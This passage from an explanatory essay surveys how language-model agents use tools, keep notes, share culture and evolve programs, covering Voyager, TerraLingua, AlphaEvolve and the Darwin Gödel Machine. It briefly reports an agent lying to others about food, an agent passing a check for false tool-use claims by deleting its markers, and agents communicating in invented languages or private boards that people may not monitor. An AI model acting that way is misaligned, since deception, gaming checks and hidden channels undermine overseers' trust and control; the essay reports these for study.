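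Astra's behaviour also looks like planning with a model. It kept notes on where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which actions to take in what order, using a shorthand it had made up for the game. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote programs that represented a maze with moving guards, searched for a route and compared their predictions with what happened. Together, the model and its tools were "Popperian" in the strict sense, as plainly as MuZero is. With the Provider Adapter harness and no such tools, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which it could not have done by blind trial and error.

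A model might also need few actions because its training included similar games. Companies have been able to train for the format since it became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence that such training affects results. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on his own unpublished puzzle games. On one with common mechanics, the model wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have discovered them by acting. On another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks the results are consistent with training on games of this type, although he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

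Harlow's monkeys also needed practice, but they still learned a general skill. Practice of this kind counts against a model only if the skill fails on games built differently, as Opus 5's partly did. Nobody has reported the same comparison for Astra.

ARC Prize says that Astra's result is a major advance but not proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and the same action always has the same effect in the same situation. A player that loses can also start the level again, whereas some mistakes at the food source with 64 sequences were fatal. A game that only counts actions measures how quickly a model learns from its mistakes, but it gives little evidence about whether the model would recognise a fatal mistake before making it.

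## Tools, records and shared discoveries among language-model agents, 2021 to now

In one setup for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra planned its moves by writing programs that other software ran. People get similar help from paper and calculators, and in Dennett's scheme a creature that thinks with such tools is Gregorian. But using a tool is easier than building up a collection of them. A model might call a tool that someone else made and keep nothing afterwards. It might also write its own tool and keep it, or pass it to other models that improve it. A model may be much better at using tools than at improving them, just as the bees and chimpanzees that learned from trained companions could succeed without adding anything to what they copied.

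### Calling a tool

Suppose a user asks a model to multiply 48,317 by 2,906.

1. The model's input describes the available tools, including a calculator, and the format for requests.
2. The model writes a request containing the two numbers and stops.
3. Other software runs the calculator and adds the result, 140,409,202, to the model's input.
4. The model continues from this longer input. It can answer the user or make another request.

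The model predicts text throughout and never does the multiplication, and its weights stay the same.

A language model still has to learn when a tool would help. In 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta taught a model called Toolformer to do this, partly by generate and test. The model inserted possible tool requests into ordinary text, and a program ran them. The program kept a request only if its result made the next words easier for the model to predict. For example, a calculator's result might help the model predict a percentage that comes next in the text. The model then learned to imitate the requests that the program had kept.

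A model that calls a calculator fits Dennett's definition, because it relies on a solution that someone else worked out. The definition is broad enough that a language model would fit it even without tools, since its words and methods also came from other people.

Different tools help with different parts of generate and test. A search engine mostly improves the candidates, by supplying information the model lacks. Running code can improve the test, because a faulty program can crash even when the model expected it to work, whereas a model that checks its own reasoning may miss its own mistakes. This advantage shrinks if the model also writes the tests that its program has to pass.

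### Keeping tools and notes

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, was an early agent that kept the tools it made. It played *Minecraft* by having GPT-4 write programs that controlled a character. GPT-4 revised each program in response to errors until another copy of GPT-4 judged the task complete. Voyager then stored the program in a *skill library*, with a description for finding it again. Later programs could call earlier ones, so a program for making a pickaxe could reuse one for collecting wood.

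Without the library, Voyager's progress levelled off in the later stages of the game. With it, Voyager needed fewer attempts at unfamiliar tasks in a new world. The library also helped AutoGPT, another agent, which had not written any of it. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a similar format for its models. Each skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that the model opens when a task requires them.

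*TerraLingua* (2026) describes what happened when a population of agents lost access to a shared store of written notes. Twenty agents, all run by the same language model with fixed weights, started on a grid where they had to find food. Each agent could live for at most 100 time steps but could reproduce, and a simulation could last 3,000 steps. Agents could also leave notes for others to read, edit or destroy. In the "inert" condition, they could write notes but not read any.

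| Condition | Average time the population lasted | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 steps | 5.31 |
| Inert notes | 2,251 steps | 3.29 |
| Memory of the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 steps | 2.84 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 steps | 9.62 |

Agents that couldn't read notes wrote 38% fewer of them, but their populations lasted 35% longer. *TerraLingua* suggests they survived longer because they had less to process. These agents also helped one another less and were more aggressive, although aggression was rare in every condition.

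This is weak evidence that shared notes made the agents more capable. Agents may simply have less reason to write when nobody can read their notes, and the number of notes is a poor measure of their quality. Each condition also had only five runs, which varied widely in length. The result is closer to Rogers's paradox, in which copying spreads without making the population better adapted.

Some notes built on others. In one run, records of first meetings led to proposals for working together, then to a protocol for sharing energy and a detailed plan that drew on maps of food. However, another language model judged which notes had influenced which, and a longer plan is not necessarily better. Agents can also use a shared store to spread lies. One agent warned that there was little food in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to keep the others away.

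### Robots on Dennett's floors

*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) explicitly applies Dennett's categories to robots. The simplest robots, called Copybots, moved on two wheels and used a small camera to imitate one another's movements. In one run, a robot drove in a triangle and a second robot miscopied this as an angular figure of eight. Two accurate copies followed, and the figure of eight became the most common pattern in the robots' memories.

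The robots chose at random which remembered pattern to perform. Even so, the patterns became easier to copy over time, presumably because difficult ones kept changing while easy ones survived. The difficulty of copying therefore acted as a test that nobody had designed. The patterns were most stable when each robot remembered only its five most recent ones, rather than all or none.

Other robots had a "Consequence Engine", a simulator of the robot and its surroundings. Every half second, it typically simulated 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each, and the robot used the results to choose among them. When two of these robots approached each other, they usually passed smoothly. About one time in five, both moved the same way and had to adjust before passing, like people in a corridor.

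Winfield and Blackmore also proposed Storybots but had not yet tested them. One robot would say something like "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall", and a listener would run this story in its own simulator. The listener could then retell the stories that turned out to be most dangerous, so each story would have to pass a test before it spread.

| Robots | Darwinian | Skinnerian | Popperian | Gregorian |
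|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Copybots | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copybots that also learn from reward | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robots with a Consequence Engine | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Storybots (proposed) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Winfield and Blackmore do not count the Copybots as Gregorian because the robots have no internal model, even though they learn from one another. This seems right, since a robot that repeats a dance is not using the dance to think. But the robots with a Consequence Engine can plan even though they cannot learn from reward. The kinds may be nested in animals because of how animals evolved, but engineers can build a robot that lacks one of the lower layers.

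### Copying without a test

Language models already pass text to one another, often without anything like the Storybots' test in between. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens to the text. A model received a passage written by a person and rephrased it, continued it or wrote something new inspired by it. The next copy of the model did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. The experiment used six models and 20 starting passages, with five chains for each combination of model, task and passage.

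The researchers measured how rude, positive, difficult and long the texts were. Rudeness quickly fell to almost nothing. GPT-3.5's texts got shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini's got longer. Texts changed most consistently when the instructions left the model more freedom, as when it was asked to continue a passage.

Different starting texts often ended up alike. To measure this, the researchers fitted a straight line to each property:

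value after 50 steps = *I* + *s* × starting value

Suppose that for length, *I* is 400 characters and *s* is 0.2. A text of 2,000 characters then ends at 800, and one of 100 ends at 420. After 50 more steps, they reach 560 and 484. Both are approaching

*I* / (1 − *s*) = 400 / 0.8 = 500

which is called an *attractor*. Its strength is 1 − *s*, or 0.8 here. If *s* were 0, every text would reach the attractor within 50 steps.

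The result of a single step could be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's first output was less rude than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's texts were much less rude than Mistral-7B's. Perez and colleagues point out that most tests of language models measure only one response. The models in this experiment are now old, and current models may not have the same attractors.

The models altered whatever texts they received in similar directions. Each chain contained only one text at a time, so there were no rivals to select between. Someone who saw only the polite final texts might wrongly conclude that rude ones had been tried and rejected.

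Researchers disagree about how much of human culture changes by generate and test. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) describes two schools. One treats cultural change largely as selection among variants, as with genes. The other holds that people reshape ideas in predictable ways as they pass them on, so that ideas converge on stable forms. If the second school is right about some part of culture, that part can change and spread without generate and test.

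The same researchers simulated groups of ten agents that read one another's stories for ten generations. Stories in the same generation became more alike, and this happened fastest when every agent could read all the others' stories. The exception was when the instructions asked for stories that were as different as possible. The researchers call these results preliminary, but they resemble what happens in human groups, where ideas spread faster through well-connected networks and leave less variety. A population that shares everything at once can lose the variation it needs to keep improving.

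### Languages that agents make up

Passing things on can also add structure. *Searching for Structure* (2024) began with random words for coloured shapes. Pairs of language models used the words to communicate, which gradually made the language more regular. Later generations learned from part of the earlier language. In one of the resulting languages, *sunupepi* named two blue examples of a shape and *sunupitite* named three, so someone who knew these endings could guess unfamiliar words. But the regularity came with some ambiguity, since *ginupepi* named two examples of another shape whether they were blue, orange or green.

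*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that only sufficiently strong models could develop a new language together, but they could then pass it on to weaker ones. It argues that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it inherited. It also warns that people might be unable to monitor agents that communicate in their own language.

Agents can have the ingredients for cumulative progress without making any. To show progress, researchers would have to find that later generations of agents solve problems that earlier ones could not, and that they lose this ability when the inherited material is removed. Agents can start sharing without anyone planning it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had communicated through a message board of their own.

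### When models train on models' output

The chains above changed only the text, because the models' weights were fixed. Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain in which the weights changed too, and rare material disappeared first. Researchers call this kind of loss *model collapse*.

Chance alone is enough to start the process. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts that a model produces. If the next model trains on 1,000 of those texts, the probability that none of them contains the fact is

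0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a fact is missing from a new model's training text, the model can't learn it from that text, and neither can any later model that trains only on the new model's output. Genetic drift removed genes from Hinton and Nowlan's simulated population in the same way. Real training sets are much larger, which protects common facts, but some facts are always rare enough to be at risk.

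Models can train on model-written text without collapsing. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that they avoided collapse by adding each generation's output to the original human text instead of replacing that text. Selection can also help. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on answers from an earlier version of the model, after discarding the bad ones. But a test that accepts only one style of answer would still reduce variety.

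### A language model as a source of mutations

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, puts a demanding test between one generation and the next. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that improves computer programs:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an *evaluator*, which gives each new version one or more scores.
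2. The system picks a program from its archive to modify, along with others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system makes the changes and the evaluator runs the result. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs do not use up time on the harder ones.
5. Promising programs go into the archive with their scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

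The archive preserves variety as well as high scores, partly by letting separate groups of programs develop on their own.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication, a way of combining tables of numbers that much scientific computing depends on. The usual method uses 64 multiplications to combine two 4 × 4 tables. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses 7 instead of 8 for 2 × 2 tables, and applying it at two levels combines 4 × 4 tables with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows with size, because a program can treat a large table as a 4 × 4 table of smaller ones. For 1,024 × 1,024 tables, using the new method at all five levels takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

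AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly. It started from a program that searched for such methods by gradient descent, and improved that program through 15 mutations, some of which added random noise to the search. Gradient descent, an instructive process, therefore did part of the searching inside each candidate program, while selection operated on the candidates.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős's from 0.380926 to 0.380924. A larger one shortened the edge of a hexagon packed with smaller hexagons from 4.000 to 3.942.

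*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as mimicking natural selection, with the language model providing variation and the evaluator acting as the fitness function. The selection is similar, since AlphaEvolve tries many programs and rejects most of them. The variation differs, because a genetic mutation is no more likely to occur if it would help the organism, whereas AlphaEvolve's language model is given programs that scored well and can use them to propose changes that are more likely to work.

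This makes the search much shorter. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used smaller language models, needed millions. AlphaEvolve also improves with a better language model. But its test must be a program that can score the answers, which rules out tasks that need experiments by hand.

Writing a good test can be hard even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They too worked by trial and error, varying the test itself.

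### What actually improves

A rising score does not show that a system has found a new idea. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, on mathematical and programming tasks. Each run made 100 attempts to improve a program. They found that:

- The most common kind of change was to adjust a number that was already in the program. Changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often.
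- About 30% of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.
- The best program was typically only six steps from the starting program in mathematics, and four in programming. Most attempts led nowhere.
- Two of the four systems did worse on hidden tests after improving their public scores, on at least 30% of the programming problems checked. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests although its public score had gone up. Another system gained 1,606 on the same problem.

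A deleted line may be worth restoring once the rest of the program has changed. But so much repetition suggests that the systems make poor use of their own history. Showing the model successful programs from an archive may give it little information about what has already failed.

The study did not include AlphaEvolve, so its findings may not all apply to that system. AlphaEvolve's results don't seem to depend on an undisclosed technique. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work in which simple methods performed about as well as elaborate evolutionary ones. If repeated requests to a good language model are nearly as effective as evolutionary methods, much of the success comes from the variation the model supplies rather than from evolving programs over many generations.

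### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to the agent that does the programming. A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which provides tools and controls what goes into the model's input. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and let agents change this software.

The system picks an agent from an archive and has it produce a modified version of its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system adds it to the archive if it works, even if it is not the best so far. A mediocre agent may contain an idea that becomes useful several versions later, much as feathers later became useful for flight.

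The second half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's older idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls this requirement impractical. The new system tests changes instead, so it can accept changes that nobody could prove useful, as well as some that only look useful on the test.

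Performance rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had developed better tools for editing code, better ways of handling long inputs and a procedure for reviewing their own work. Versions of the system that couldn't modify themselves, or that didn't keep a varied archive, did significantly worse.

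These are large gains for a model with fixed weights, but people chose the tests, and the system could not change how it picked agents from the archive. The approach also assumes that an agent better at ordinary programming will be better at improving itself. In a separate experiment, one agent got a perfect score on a check for false claims about tool use by removing the markers the check relied on. Zhang and colleagues isolated the agents from other systems and warned users that code written by a model may behave destructively even if it is very unlikely to be malicious.

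### What remains when the weights stay the same

| | What varies | What tests it | What is kept | Who pays for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single tool call | Requests, if the model tries more than one | The result, if it reveals the mistake | Nothing once the context ends | The user |
| Voyager | Programs for a task | The game, and GPT-4's judgement | Code in the skill library | A character in a game |
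| A chain of models | The wording, with no rival versions | Nothing | The latest text | Readers |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | The evaluator | An archive of programs and scores | Whoever pays for the computing, and users if the test misses something |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own software | Programming tasks | An archive of agents | The same people |

In every row where the system keeps anything, it keeps text or code outside the network. Other agents can use it immediately, which no animal can do with another's habits, and people can usually read it and delete what is wrong. But a model has to process stored text again each time it uses it, because storing the text doesn't change the network.

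In Dennett's tower, natural selection is at the bottom and culture at the top. AlphaEvolve connects the two, because a model that learned from human writing supplies the mutations for a new process of selection. According to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve also found a way to cut the training time of the language model it runs on by 1%. Engineers can also fine-tune a model on the best programs in an archive, so that the weights that produce the next variants include what selection found.
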